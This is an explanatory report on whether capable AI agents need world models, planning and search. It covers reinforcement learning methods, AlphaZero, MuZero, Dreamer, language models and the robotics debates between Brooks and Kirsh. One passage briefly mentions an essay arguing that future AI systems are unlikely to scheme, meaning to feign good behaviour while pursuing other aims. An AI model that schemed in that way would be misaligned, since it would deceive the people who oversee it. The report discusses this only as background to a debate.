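# Must capable AI agents use world models, planning and search?

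## What "model-free" and "model-based" mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns to act from reward. The agent attempts a task, such as playing a game, steering a robot or writing a proof, and receives a score. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high scores become more likely. The methods fall into two families. Model-based methods use a model of the agent's surroundings that predicts the likely results of its actions. Model-free methods have no such model and learn from experience which actions lead to high scores.

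Researchers disagree about how capable model-free agents can become. Some think an agent must model its surroundings and plan by searching through possible futures to be generally intelligent, or superhuman at mathematics, programming or strategy. Others think learned reactions are enough. A third view, compatible with either, is that training without a model can produce an agent that models and plans. The disagreement arises partly because people apply "model-free" and "model-based" to at least four different things, and an agent can be model-based in one respect and model-free in another.

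### States, actions, rewards and values

Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, such as the position on a chessboard, and picks an action a. The environment returns a next state s′ and a reward r, which is a single number. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given s and a, and a reward function determines r. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. A robot with one camera can't see most of the building, so its current observation leaves out some of this information. To handle such cases, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lets the agent's choice depend on its whole history of observations and actions.

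The rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action is its policy, written π. A policy may name one action or give a probability to each. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets it to 0.997 for the agent Dreamer, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

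A value function estimates the return. The most important one here is the action-value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An action's value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes where chance plays a part. This relation, called the Bellman equation, lets an agent learn from a single step without waiting for the episode to end.

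### Learning without a model

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-free methods into those that learn values and those that improve the policy directly. Q-learning is the classic method of learning values, and Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give it a section of its own. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step it changes one entry:

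Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest table entry for any action a′ available in the new state s′. The expression in brackets is the error, which is the action's value as estimated from this step minus its current value in the table. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in one update. To act, the agent takes the action with the largest entry for its current state, but occasionally picks one at random so that it keeps trying different actions. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the entries.

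That formula contains no transition probabilities. The agent observes the next state, s′, but uses it only to look up a value, and the table doesn't record which state the action led to.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy itself. The agent acts, sees the return R, and shifts its parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside the policy) so that the action it took becomes more likely if R was better than usual and less likely if R was worse:

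θ ← θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The baseline b is the usual return, and the last factor is the direction to move θ to make action a more probable in state s. For example, an agent can go left for a reward of 10 or right for a reward of 5, and so far it picks each half of the time, so its average reward is 7.5. If it goes left, the reward is 2.5 above average. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one adjustable preference for each action, a single update then raises the probability of left from 50% to about 56%. Repeated updates produce a policy that nearly always goes left, and the agent never needs to predict what going left leads to.

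### World models, planning and search

A world model is anything that predicts what will follow from an action in a given state. The agent can be given the model, like the rules of chess, or learn it. Moerland and colleagues test for a model by whether the agent has what they call reversible access, meaning that it can try an action from some state, look at the outcome, then go back to the same state and try another, in any order and any number of times. An agent without a model has to continue from whatever state its last action led to. If it knocks over a glass and breaks it, it can't go back to the unbroken glass and try something else.

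Zhu defines a world model more broadly, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in a way that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. It is hard to think of a competent agent that lacks one in this sense, so the claim that capable agents need world models becomes nearly automatic. The rest of this report uses the narrower definition because it leaves the question open, though its boundary is fuzzy. Many model-free agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past experiences that they learn from repeatedly, and Moerland and colleagues point out that this store is itself a crude model, since it records what followed what.

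Planning means choosing an action by working out the consequences of alternatives. Search is planning by generating and comparing many candidate sequences of actions. Exhaustive search soon becomes infeasible. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 729 million possible sequences of six moves, so a practical search has to be selective about which sequences it examines.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the method that matters most in this debate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) that combines MCTS with a neural network. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, known as the prior, and an estimate of how the game will end. The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and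 possible later positions as branches, repeating the same four steps hundreds of times.

The search begins each round by selecting a path. Starting from the root it goes down the tree, and at every position it takes the move with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value over the earlier rounds that passed through it. P is the network's prior for the move. N counts all the visits so far to the moves available in this position, n counts the visits to this particular move, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the whole bonus. A move that the network likes but the search has hardly tried gets a large bonus. As n grows the bonus shrinks, and Q comes to dominate. Suppose that c is 1.25 and that the search has spent 100 visits on a position with three moves:

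| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.65 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Move A has the best record, but the next visit goes to B because A has already had 80 visits and B only 19. Move C has the largest bonus of the three, but its one visit went badly. The value 1.25 comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which describes MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. In that paper, c rises slightly as visits accumulate, from 1.25 to about 1.29 over a search of 800 rounds.

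Eventually the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The search adds it, with a new branch for each move and every visit count at zero, and runs the network once to evaluate it. (Older versions of MCTS instead played random moves to the end of the game, hence "Monte Carlo".) The search then backs up the result by adding one visit to every move on the path and including the result in each move's average, Q. If the new position under B has a value of 0.70 for the player to move at the root, B's average rises from 0.50 to 0.51. In a two-player game, the sign of the result flips at every other level because a good result for one player is bad for the other.

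When the search rounds run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits or, during training, picks moves in proportion to their visits. Silver and colleagues ran 800 rounds per move in training. They then trained the network to bring its priors closer to each move's share of the visits, and its value estimate closer to the actual outcome of the game. A better network improves the search, which in turn produces better training targets. This is a case of amortisation, which means doing computation during training so that a quick learned response can later replace some of the search.

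### A reward that moves

Suppose the earlier agent with two options has thoroughly learned that left gives a reward of 10 and right gives 5. Then the reward for left drops to 0.

A planner whose model someone corrects needs no further experience. It compares 0 with 5 and goes right on the very next trial.

The Q-learner's table holds two values, 10 for left and 5 for right, and the agent can lower the first only by going left and getting no reward. No later state follows, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each such trial multiplies the value for left by 0.9. Over the first six trials it falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6, 5.9 and 5.3, which is still higher than the value for right. After the seventh trial it is 10 × 0.9⁷, about 4.8, and the agent switches to right.

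The model-free learner takes longer to adjust when the reward is further from the choice. Suppose going left leads first to a corridor, with the reward at the far end, and future rewards are not discounted. The entry for the corridor must now start to fall before the entry for going left can, and the same arithmetic gives seventeen trials instead of seven, while the planner still needs none.

The difference in speed depends on the details of the example. The model-free agent needs seven trials because its learning rate is 0.1. At 0.5 it would switch after two, though its choices would also become erratic when rewards were noisy. More importantly, someone told the planner about the change. If it had to learn this from experience, updating its model's estimate of the reward at the same rate of 0.1, it would also need seven trials. The advantage of having a model is that correcting one fact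 changes every decision that depends on it. A model-free agent could react just as fast if its observations included a sign reading "left is empty" and its training had included many such signs. Psychologists draw a similar contrast between habitual and goal-directed behaviour in animals, which Sutton and Barto discuss in their chapter on psychology.

### Four things the label can describe

Calling an agent "model-based" can mean any of four things. It can mean that a world model helped produce the agent's policy during training, or that engineers built a predictive component into its architecture. It can also mean that the agent plans by comparing possible futures when it acts, rather than using a reactive policy, which responds to each situation with a fixed, short computation. Finally, it can mean that the agent's weights, the numbers set by training, contain predictive information. This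 information is called an implicit world model, and a network may have one even without a predictive component.

Five systems show how far these can vary independently. Three have already appeared. The fourth, Dreamer, learns a world model and practises inside it. The fifth is a language model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check rewards correct answers.

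| System | Training | Architecture | Computation when acting | Information in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner with a table | Model-free | A table of values | Looks up the largest entry | Expected returns, no next states |
| AlphaZero | Model-based, with the rules supplied | Network, rules simulator, tree search | MCTS | Priors and values; the rules sit outside the network |
| MuZero | Model-based, with a learned model | Network with a predictive part, tree search | MCTS inside the learned model | An explicit predictor |
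| Dreamer | Model-based, with a learned model | Separate world model, actor and critic | Reactive | An explicit predictor |
| Language model after RLVR | Model-free in the reward stage | One network, no separate predictor of consequences | Fixed work per token; planning across the text in dispute | Implicit, extent in dispute |

AlphaZero and MuZero get their models from different sources. AlphaZero searches with a perfect simulator of the game, while MuZero learns a function that takes an internal state and a candidate move and produces the next internal state. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained this function only to help predict rewards, values and good moves accurately, which doesn't require the internal states to correspond to actual board positions. So MuZero has a world model in the sense that matters for planning, but that model may not represent the board.

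The MuZero work also includes a small experiment in which a trained agent stopped planning while its training, architecture and weights stayed the same. The agent normally ran 50 rounds of search per move on Atari video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut that to one, which amounts to taking whatever move the policy network proposes, and the agent still played well.

Dreamer is the system most likely to cause misunderstandings about these terms. Hafner and colleagues train three networks. The world model compresses what the agent senses into a compact state and predicts how that state will change and what reward will follow. The critic estimates returns, and the actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn entirely from sequences that the world model generates, 16 steps at a time, and the critic estimates the return beyond those steps. Training is therefore thoroughly model-based,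 but the rule that improves the actor is a policy gradient, much like the one above, applied to generated rather than real experience. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples from the actor, as Hafner and colleagues put it, "without lookahead planning". Part of the world model keeps running because the actor needs its summary of what has happened so far, but it doesn't predict future states. Zhu reports a similar case from robotics. Fast-WAM learned to predict video and actions together, but it acts without predicting future frames and performs competitively with systems that do predict them.

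The language model is harder to classify. The reward stage uses no world model. The model writes an answer, the check passes or fails it, and training makes passing answers more likely. But the model was first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, much of it about what people did and what happened as a result. Zhu shows why this blurs the categories. If an agent's history is written as alternating observations and actions, a network that learns to continue it has to learn both a policy (which action comes next) and a world model (which observation follows an action), and it learns them by the same method. Zhu adds that plausible continuations don't guarantee accurate predictions, especially for unfamiliar actions or over long stretches of time. Whether to call the whole process model-free therefore depends on whether one counts the pretraining.

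The language model's way of acting is just as hard to classify. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so taken one token at a time it is a reactive policy. But before it answers, it may write thousands of tokens of intermediate text, its chain of thought, in which it can propose an approach, follow it for a while and drop it for another. Over the whole answer it may therefore be planning, though the network has no built-in search procedure.

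Suppose one researcher claims that no model-free system will ever do original mathematics, and another offers a language model trained by RLVR as a counterexample. The first replies that the model does plan, because it works through alternatives in its chain of thought. They may agree on every fact about the system. The second is talking about how it was trained and the first about what it does when it acts, and neither has given a reason to think that one settles the other. Similarly, evidence that a network's weights contain enough information to predict the consequences of its actions is not by itself evidence that the network uses those predictions when it chooses.

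## The case that general intelligence needs planning, and the frog-retina comparison

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that future AI systems are very unlikely to scheme, meaning to feign good behaviour while pursuing other aims. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, part of the debate about the essay concerned how far planning can change what an agent does. Belrose thought an agent would search only as much as it needed to perform well. One commenter agreed, but replied that an agent will find more search worthwhile the smarter it is and the more computing power it has. The commenter also accused Belrose of arguing as though artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do nearly any intellectual task) would be a "gigantic frog retina".

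The commenter thinks anything that deserves the name AGI will obviously plan, search and model the world. The reasons for this view don't all support the same conclusion.

### A separate response for every opponent

A reactive policy has to contain, before the agent acts, a suitable response to each kind of situation it will meet. Other people multiply the situations. Suppose a poker player with a worthless hand can bet 50 to win a pot of 100. If the opponent folds with probability p, the bluff earns on average

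100p − 50(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above one third. Against someone who folds half of the time the bluff earns 25, and against someone who folds one time in five it loses 20. An agent that can do this calculation needs only one new fact about each new opponent. An agent that learned by trial and error what works against each opponent would have to start again with every stranger, and would have to store a separate set of responses for each.

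The commenter generalised from cases like this, giving poker and management as examples, and thought it would be bizarre for an AGI to learn a new policy for every agent it met. Learning once how agents behave, and then planning with that knowledge, takes far fewer parameters and training examples, and it works even with agents the AGI hasn't met before.

But this assumes that the reactive agent learns about each opponent separately, and a neural network doesn't have to. Suppose a network trains against thousands of opponents, and its input includes how often the current one has folded. It could learn to bluff whenever that opponent has folded more than about one time in three. This single fixed reaction also works against new opponents. To react this way, the network must have learned something that helps predict opponents' behavior, so the argument from economy is a good reason to expect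 capable agents to have at least an implicit world model. It is a weaker reason to expect them to search. It gets stronger when a good bluff depends on what both players will do over several more rounds, because the network then has to fit more of the calculation into one fixed reaction.

### Improving on a starting policy

The commenter also argued that planning can improve any policy, however bad. Suppose an agent comes to two forks in a row. If it goes left at the first, it can choose between rewards of 0 and 7 at the second. If it goes right, both options give 4. An agent that always picks at random earns 3.75 on average. If it instead looks one step ahead and judges each side by what the random policy would earn there, left is worth 3.5 and right is worth 4, so it goes right and earns 4. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds the reward of 7 and goes left to get it.

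A theorem supports the first of these gains. If an agent works out the value of every action under its current policy, then switches to the highest-valued action in each state, the new policy is never worse than the old one. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, repeating these two steps leads to the best possible policy from any starting policy. A related method, value iteration, begins with arbitrary guesses about the value of each state and revises them by looking one step ahead. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest remaining error by the discount factor γ or less, so when γ is 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce that error by at least 99%.

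The commenter's extreme example was Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts, which has no learned policy but still converges on the best move if it runs long enough. The practical example is AlphaZero, which went from random moves to superhuman play.

These guarantees require an accurate model and enough computation. Suppose the 7 in the example is a mistake in the agent's model and the true reward there is 0. The agent that looks two steps ahead now earns 0, while one that chooses at random still earns 2 on average. Planners are prone to this failure because they look for the futures their model rates highest, and those include the ones it overrates. The rules of chess and Go provide an exact model, but nobody has one of what a company's competitors will do over the next ten years. Computation is a problem even with an exact model, since one sweep of value iteration visits every state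 and chess has far too many.

None of this shows that planning is necessary. If a reactive policy already chooses the best action, planning can't improve it. So the disagreement is about whether training could feasibly produce a reactive policy that good in fields as varied as mathematics and strategy.

### The network as a cache

On the commenter's account, search does the improving and AlphaZero's network is only a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the program from working them out again. A cache makes a program faster without changing what it computes. A commenter on another LessWrong essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, made a similar distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out a good action when it needs one, while an amortised optimiser relies on what it learned earlier, as AlphaZero's network does.

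This accurately describes how AlphaZero trains, but "cache" understates what the network learns. The network proposes sensible moves in positions that no search has examined, which an ordinary cache could not do, so it must have learned something more general than a list of results. MuZero's Atari results with a single round of search per move suggest that such a network may also need little search on some tasks.

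The "cache of search" description also doesn't fit every network. Policy-gradient training involves no search whose results the network could store. Applying the description to a network trained this way assumes that competence really comes from search, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Language models and the haircut poem

The commenter denied that current language models are purely model-free. Their pretraining and their chains of thought both count in favour of this.

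The debate resumed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. One participant's favourite test for language models, taken from Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, was to ask for a tragic poem about a haircut in six rhyming lines, with every word beginning with "s". The participant argued that nobody could do this well without planning or revision, and had never seen a language model manage it. The third version from o1-preview had only one word that broke the rule, "the". When the participant asked for another correction, the model spent 14 seconds thinking and returned the poem from Lem's book. The participant took this as a sign that the model had searched until it reached an answer it would normally avoid.

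Other readers then tried older models. One got a passable poem from GPT-4o mini after several revisions. Another got one from GPT-4o by telling it to talk to itself about the problem first, although its other two attempts in the same answer broke the rule. Extra text seems to help, but a handful of poems can't show how the models found them. The text might help by letting a model compare alternatives, or just because writing more involves more computation of every kind. And o1-preview's flawless answer was one it had memorised.

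### The challenge to the other side

The commenter finished by challenging anyone who thinks that AGI won't plan, model or search to say what kind of algorithm it would use instead, and how that algorithm could become superhuman at programming, mathematics and long-term strategy.

Belrose had not claimed that it could. She had only denied that search would take an agent arbitrarily far from where its training left it. The challenge is also hard to meet because a counterexample would have to learn without a model, contain no model, never search or plan, and not maximise anything. A language model trained by RLVR meets the first condition if one ignores pretraining, but it probably fails the second and may well fail the third. Someone who believes that model-free training is enough to produce AGI can therefore accept everything the commenter said about the finished system.

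In a related discussion, a defender of the same position conceded that a purely model-free AGI is conceivable, for instance if there were a simulated environment for every task, but argued that the computing requirements would quickly become astronomical. On this view, the objection to model-free AGI is that it would need too much computing, rather than that it is impossible. How much it would need depends on how well networks generalise from the situations they have trained on to others, which researchers can measure.

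The same discussion included a biological argument. Model-free learning is simpler, much of what many animals do looks model-free, and animals that plan, such as humans, also learn without a model. This suggests that model-free learning came first and planning was added later, which is presumably why a frog seemed like a good example of an animal that doesn't plan.

### What a frog's eye does

Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their famous experiments on the frog's retina in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). They recorded electrical signals from single fibres of the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. The frog faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere, and they moved small objects across the inner surface with a magnet held on the outside.

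Lettvin and his colleagues found that the fibres of the frog's optic nerve fell into four main groups, each of which responded to a particular pattern within a patch of the frog's view. One group responded to sharp edges, one to small dark shapes with a curved outline, one to moving edges and one to dimming. If the eye worked like a camera, each fibre would signal the brightness of one point.

The fibres that responded to small curved shapes became known as bug detectors. Such a fibre responds best when a dark object smaller than its patch enters the patch, stops, and then moves around intermittently. It keeps responding when the lighting changes or when a picture of grass and flowers moves behind the object, but it does not respond to the moving picture alone. The frog's feeding habits fit these signals. It will leap at almost any small thing that moves like an insect, and it can starve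 to death surrounded by food that lies still.

The commenter had this kind of processing in mind. The retina turns a pattern into a signal without predicting what would happen if the frog jumped. But the retina is a sense organ that passes signals to a brain. It doesn't decide to jump, and its bug detectors can't account for everything the frog does.

In *Two Visual Systems in the Frog* (1973), David Ingle reported removing the tectum, the main visual centre of a frog's brain, on one side. The severed nerve fibres grew back into the tectum on the other side and formed a reversed map of the scene. The rewired frogs snapped at the mirror image of the prey's true position. Yet they still stepped round barriers correctly, so a different pathway must guide them past obstacles.

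*Do Toads Plan Routes?* (1982) describes an experiment in which Thomas Collett placed a fence of upright posts between toads and their prey, which the toads could see through the gaps. Sometimes the toads went straight for the prey, and sometimes they walked to the end of the fence first and then turned towards the prey. An animal that simply headed for whatever excited its bug detectors wouldn't make that detour, because the first part doesn't lead towards the food.

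A detour isn't proof of planning, though. Michael Arbib and Donald House later modelled this behaviour using a fixed rule that doesn't compare routes. In their model, the prey attracts the toad, the fence repels it, and the toad moves in the direction where the combined effect is strongest. This produces a detour round a simple fence. A test for planning would need barriers where such a rule and a comparison of routes lead to different paths, such as a deep U-shaped enclosure where the rule would lead the toad into a dead end.

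The comparison exaggerates, because a frog is much more than its retina, but it may be fair to treat a frog as a mostly reactive animal. We can't infer from either point how much a system with vastly more capacity and training than a frog could do by reacting alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks looked at simple animals and drew nearly the opposite lesson, that a great deal of intelligent behaviour needs no internal model.

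### Byrnes, LeCun and Sutton

Some well-known researchers also put planning at the centre of their picture of advanced AI, but they mean different things by it.

In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, described the design he expects AGI to have. It has three learned parts. A world model predicts what would happen, a value function judges whether that would be desirable, and a planner uses both to choose actions. Programmers write a fourth part, which calculates the rewards that train the value function.

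The value function in this design rates the concepts in the world model. An idea such as "differentiate both sides of the equation" can therefore have its own value, and the agent can gradually learn which problems it helps with. Value can also spread from goals to means. If the agent wants to invent a better microscope and its planner works out that a smaller laser would make this possible, the value function has to start rating the smaller laser highly too, so that the agent will work on it. Byrnes expects all three parts to keep learning while the agent is in use. Otherwise the agent couldn't pick up a new idea in a conversation and still rely on it months later.

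He expects this design mainly because it is a natural extension of systems like MuZero and because he thinks the human brain works in roughly the same way. If he is right about the brain, the design can certainly produce general intelligence, whereas all other routes are less certain, and neuroscientists would also be working towards it. This is an argument that planning agents are a likely route to AGI, and it would still hold if someone found another route. But it depends on a theory of the brain that many neuroscientists would dispute.

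Early in 2026, Byrnes still expected a different kind of system to overtake language models eventually. He admitted that language models can do more than he would have guessed in advance. He had also stopped predicting that they would plateau, since even chess programs keep improving at chess. He now claims that language models will always fall short of the human brain in some ways, and that they struggle more the further a task is from anything in books, on the internet or in data that companies have commissioned.

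Byrnes also doubts that a language model could build up knowledge indefinitely by training on its own conclusions. Training would lock in its mistakes, and those confident errors would lead to others. Another participant in that exchange answered that agents could run experiments and have people review the results before anyone trained on them. Mathematics is a good place to test this disagreement, because an automatic proof checker can catch errors before training locks them in. But Byrnes's own standard is more demanding, since he points out that human mathematicians invented the subject from scratch without proof assistants.

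Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent can act in two ways. In the simpler mode it follows a reactive policy. In the other mode the agent proposes a sequence of actions, its world model predicts the states s₁, s₂, … that would follow, and a further component assigns each state a cost C. The agent then adjusts the actions to make the total as small as possible:

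C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

LeCun's agent carries out the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. MCTS builds a tree of separate moves, but LeCun's agent can work out how a slight change to each action would affect the total cost, and use this to improve the whole sequence at once. This method suits a robot arm, which can move by any amount, better than it suits chess.

LeCun still wants agents to have reactive policies. He expects the agent to train its policy on the results of its planning, so that a skill which at first requires deliberation becomes automatic. This is another form of amortisation, and it reserves planning for situations where the agent has no ready response. He has long maintained that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't give them an adequate model of the physical world or a proper way to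 plan in it. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would pursue his alternative.

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, has argued for planning with learned models since he introduced the Dyna architecture around 1990. A Dyna agent applies the Q-learning update to each real step and also uses the step to improve a model. It then picks states and actions it has met before, uses the model to predict what would follow, and applies the same update to these simulated steps. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, keeps the main idea and has planning run in the background while the agent acts.

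Sutton therefore insists on a world model and planning, but not on search when the agent chooses an action. A Dyna agent acts as reactively as the Q-learner. Sutton would agree with the LessWrong commenter that a general intelligence needs to plan, but an agent built to his specification could still respond to each situation with a quick, fixed computation.

They also disagree about language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that these models predict what a person would say, not what will happen, so they have no real model of the world. LeCun's criticism is similar. The commenter counted language models among the systems that are not purely model-free, so their achievements in programming and mathematics fit the claim that capable systems model and plan. Sutton and LeCun can't use those achievements to support that claim, because if language models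 lack an adequate world model, a system can achieve this much in both fields without one.

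## The case that learned reactions are enough

The best-known attempt to build intelligence without models started with robots. In the 1980s most mobile robots built an internal map of the scene, planned a path through it and then carried out the plan. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that explicit models of the world only get in the way of simple intelligent behaviour.

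### Robots without maps

Brooks could cite working robots as evidence. Flynn and Brooks (1987) reported in *MIT Mobile Robots* that the project began in January 1985 and had four working robots by November 1987.

The first robot, Allen, had sonar sensors and three layers of control. The lowest layer prevented collisions by treating each object the sonar detected as if it pushed the robot away, then moving the robot in the direction of the combined pushes. The next layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so and combined it with those pushes, so that Allen wandered without hitting things. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. All three layers ran at once, and a higher layer could override signals in the one below, but no layer kept a lasting map or compared routes.

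A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from the MIT offices. Its arm reached out when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. So if someone handed Herbert a can, it would carry the can away just as if it had found the can itself. A robot following a plan would first have had to detect that its plan was out of date.

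Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that looks again whenever it needs a fact doesn't have to store or predict that fact, and what it sees is always up to date. (An agent that writes software can do much the same by running its code instead of predicting the output.)

Brooks also argued from evolution. Insects appeared roughly three billion years after the first single cells, whereas people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react well, and he wanted AI to develop in the same order (Jordanous, 2020). Instead, computers beat the world chess champion, and later wrote proofs, long before any robot could tidy an ordinary house. This supports Brooks's view that perception and movement are hard, but it counts against his view that they have to come first.

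### Kirsh's tea tray

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks the same year in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent behaviour needs no reasoning, and tried to identify the point at which reasoning becomes necessary.

Kirsh gives a jigsaw puzzle as an example of a task that reactions can handle. Whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap, both of which the player can see, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. The player may have to search the table for the right piece but never has to think ahead. Kirsh concluded that reactions are enough when the agent can perceive what it needs to choose well and its choice won't later have bad effects that it can't undo.

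He listed five kinds of activity that often break these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events that one can't yet perceive
- using advice or a recipe that someone has written from another point of view
- solving problems, such as rearranging a fridge to make room for a new pot
- creative activities, including much of language and music

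Making tea for guests involves several of these. A robot like Herbert might manage the pouring and stirring. But the number of cups depends on how many people are sitting in another room, and the best way to load the tray depends on what else has to go on it and on the route to the parlour.

The simplest answer to Kirsh is to give the agent memory. A policy can use past observations, so an agent that has seen four guests arrive can still fetch four cups when it reaches the kitchen. Kirsh accepted that simple machines can store some information about the future, but expected them to become unreliable once the future branches in complicated ways. He was thinking of Brooks's robots, which were networks of tiny hand-built circuits. A modern neural network has billions of adjustable parameters and can learn from millions of attempts. Kirsh left room for this when he wrote that a creature without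 foresight would have to be "pre-tuned to the future", and training on thousands of tea trays does this by tuning an agent to what usually happens to them. His objection is stronger for problems unlike anything in the training, because the agent has not been tuned for them.

Brooks gave another answer in *New Approaches to Robotics*, also from 1991. He reported that robots built in his style now had representations, plans and goals, although no central part of the robot managed them. One was Toto, which Maja Matarić built at MIT. As Toto followed the walls of a building, it assigned a small process to each landmark and linked the processes of neighbouring landmarks. When someone gave Toto a destination, that landmark's process sent a signal that spread from neighbour to neighbour, and Toto used the signal to choose which way to go at each landmark.

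This shows that planning doesn't require a central planner, but Toto does still plan. Its links record which landmark follows which, and the spreading signal finds a route. Brooks could therefore only answer Kirsh this way by giving up the claim that robots don't need models.

Even if Kirsh is right, it doesn't follow that agents must search. His paper is about concepts, by which he means the ability to recognise that different things share a property and to use that property in new combinations. He says people often think with concepts but without any detailed world model, for instance when they recall a similar case or draw an analogy. Thinking with concepts can also be quick, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second. A trained network might therefore have concepts in Kirsh's sense without ever comparing possible futures.

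### What "Reward is enough" claims

Thirty years later, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, published *Reward is enough* (2021) with three colleagues, including Satinder Singh and Richard Sutton. People often read the paper as a defence of model-free AGI. It proposes that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as ways of getting more reward.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, the agent would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand how tides move stones. Eventually it would do better by persuading people to help, inventing machinery or running a pebble-collecting company. The reward is simple, but the world is so complicated that collecting many pebbles takes many different abilities. The paper conjectures that a powerful agent learning by trial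 and error in such a world would in practice become generally intelligent.

"Reward is enough" doesn't rule out models or planning. Its list of the abilities a hungry squirrel needs includes planning where to hide nuts. It says an agent could improve its policy directly or learn a model and plan with it, and leaves the choice open. AlphaZero, its main example of success, searches with a perfect simulator of the game. So someone who thinks AGI must plan can accept the whole hypothesis and add that planning is one of the abilities that reward will produce.

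Herbert Roitblat's reply on the website TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis too vague to mean much. He has a point about part of it, since any agent that masters an environment must have the abilities needed to master it. But the conjecture about learning could be false, because trial and error might take far too long to find such an agent. For example, an agent that gets a steady reward for picking up pebbles by hand is very unlikely to found a company by accident and discover that this brings more reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues say they offer no guarantee about how much experience learning would take.

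### When the policy is simpler than the world

There are also practical reasons to do without a model. One is that choosing well can be much easier than predicting what will happen.

Catching a ball is a good example. Suppose there is no air resistance and the ball will land after T seconds. After t seconds its height is ½ × g × t × (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it still has to travel a horizontal distance of v × (T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. For a fielder standing where the ball will land, the slope of the line of sight to the ball is the height divided by the distance:

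g × t / 2v

When a fielder is standing where a fly ball will land, the slope of their line of sight to the ball grows at a constant rate. The growth speeds up if the fielder is too far forward and slows down if they are too far back, so they only have to run backwards when it speeds up and forwards when it slows down. The psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed people catching balls in the 1990s and found that they ran in a way that kept the rate nearly constant. By contrast, a model that predicted the landing point would need the ball's speed, its spin and the wind.

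Some strategy games have rules like this too. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There are 223,317 ways to play this game to the end, but the first player can win every time by leaving a multiple of four after each turn.

A policy that discards so much information is good for only one purpose. The fielder's rule can't predict whether a ball will hit a window if nobody catches it, and the counter rule fails if the player who takes the last counter loses. Nobody has found a comparable rule for chess, let alone for running a company. These examples show that a good policy can be simpler than the world it acts in, but not how often this happens in the fields where people want AGI to be superhuman.

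### Compounding errors

Models also make mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, and any mistake ruins the rest of the prediction. The chance that it gets 50 steps in a row right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 200 steps, the chance is about 13%.

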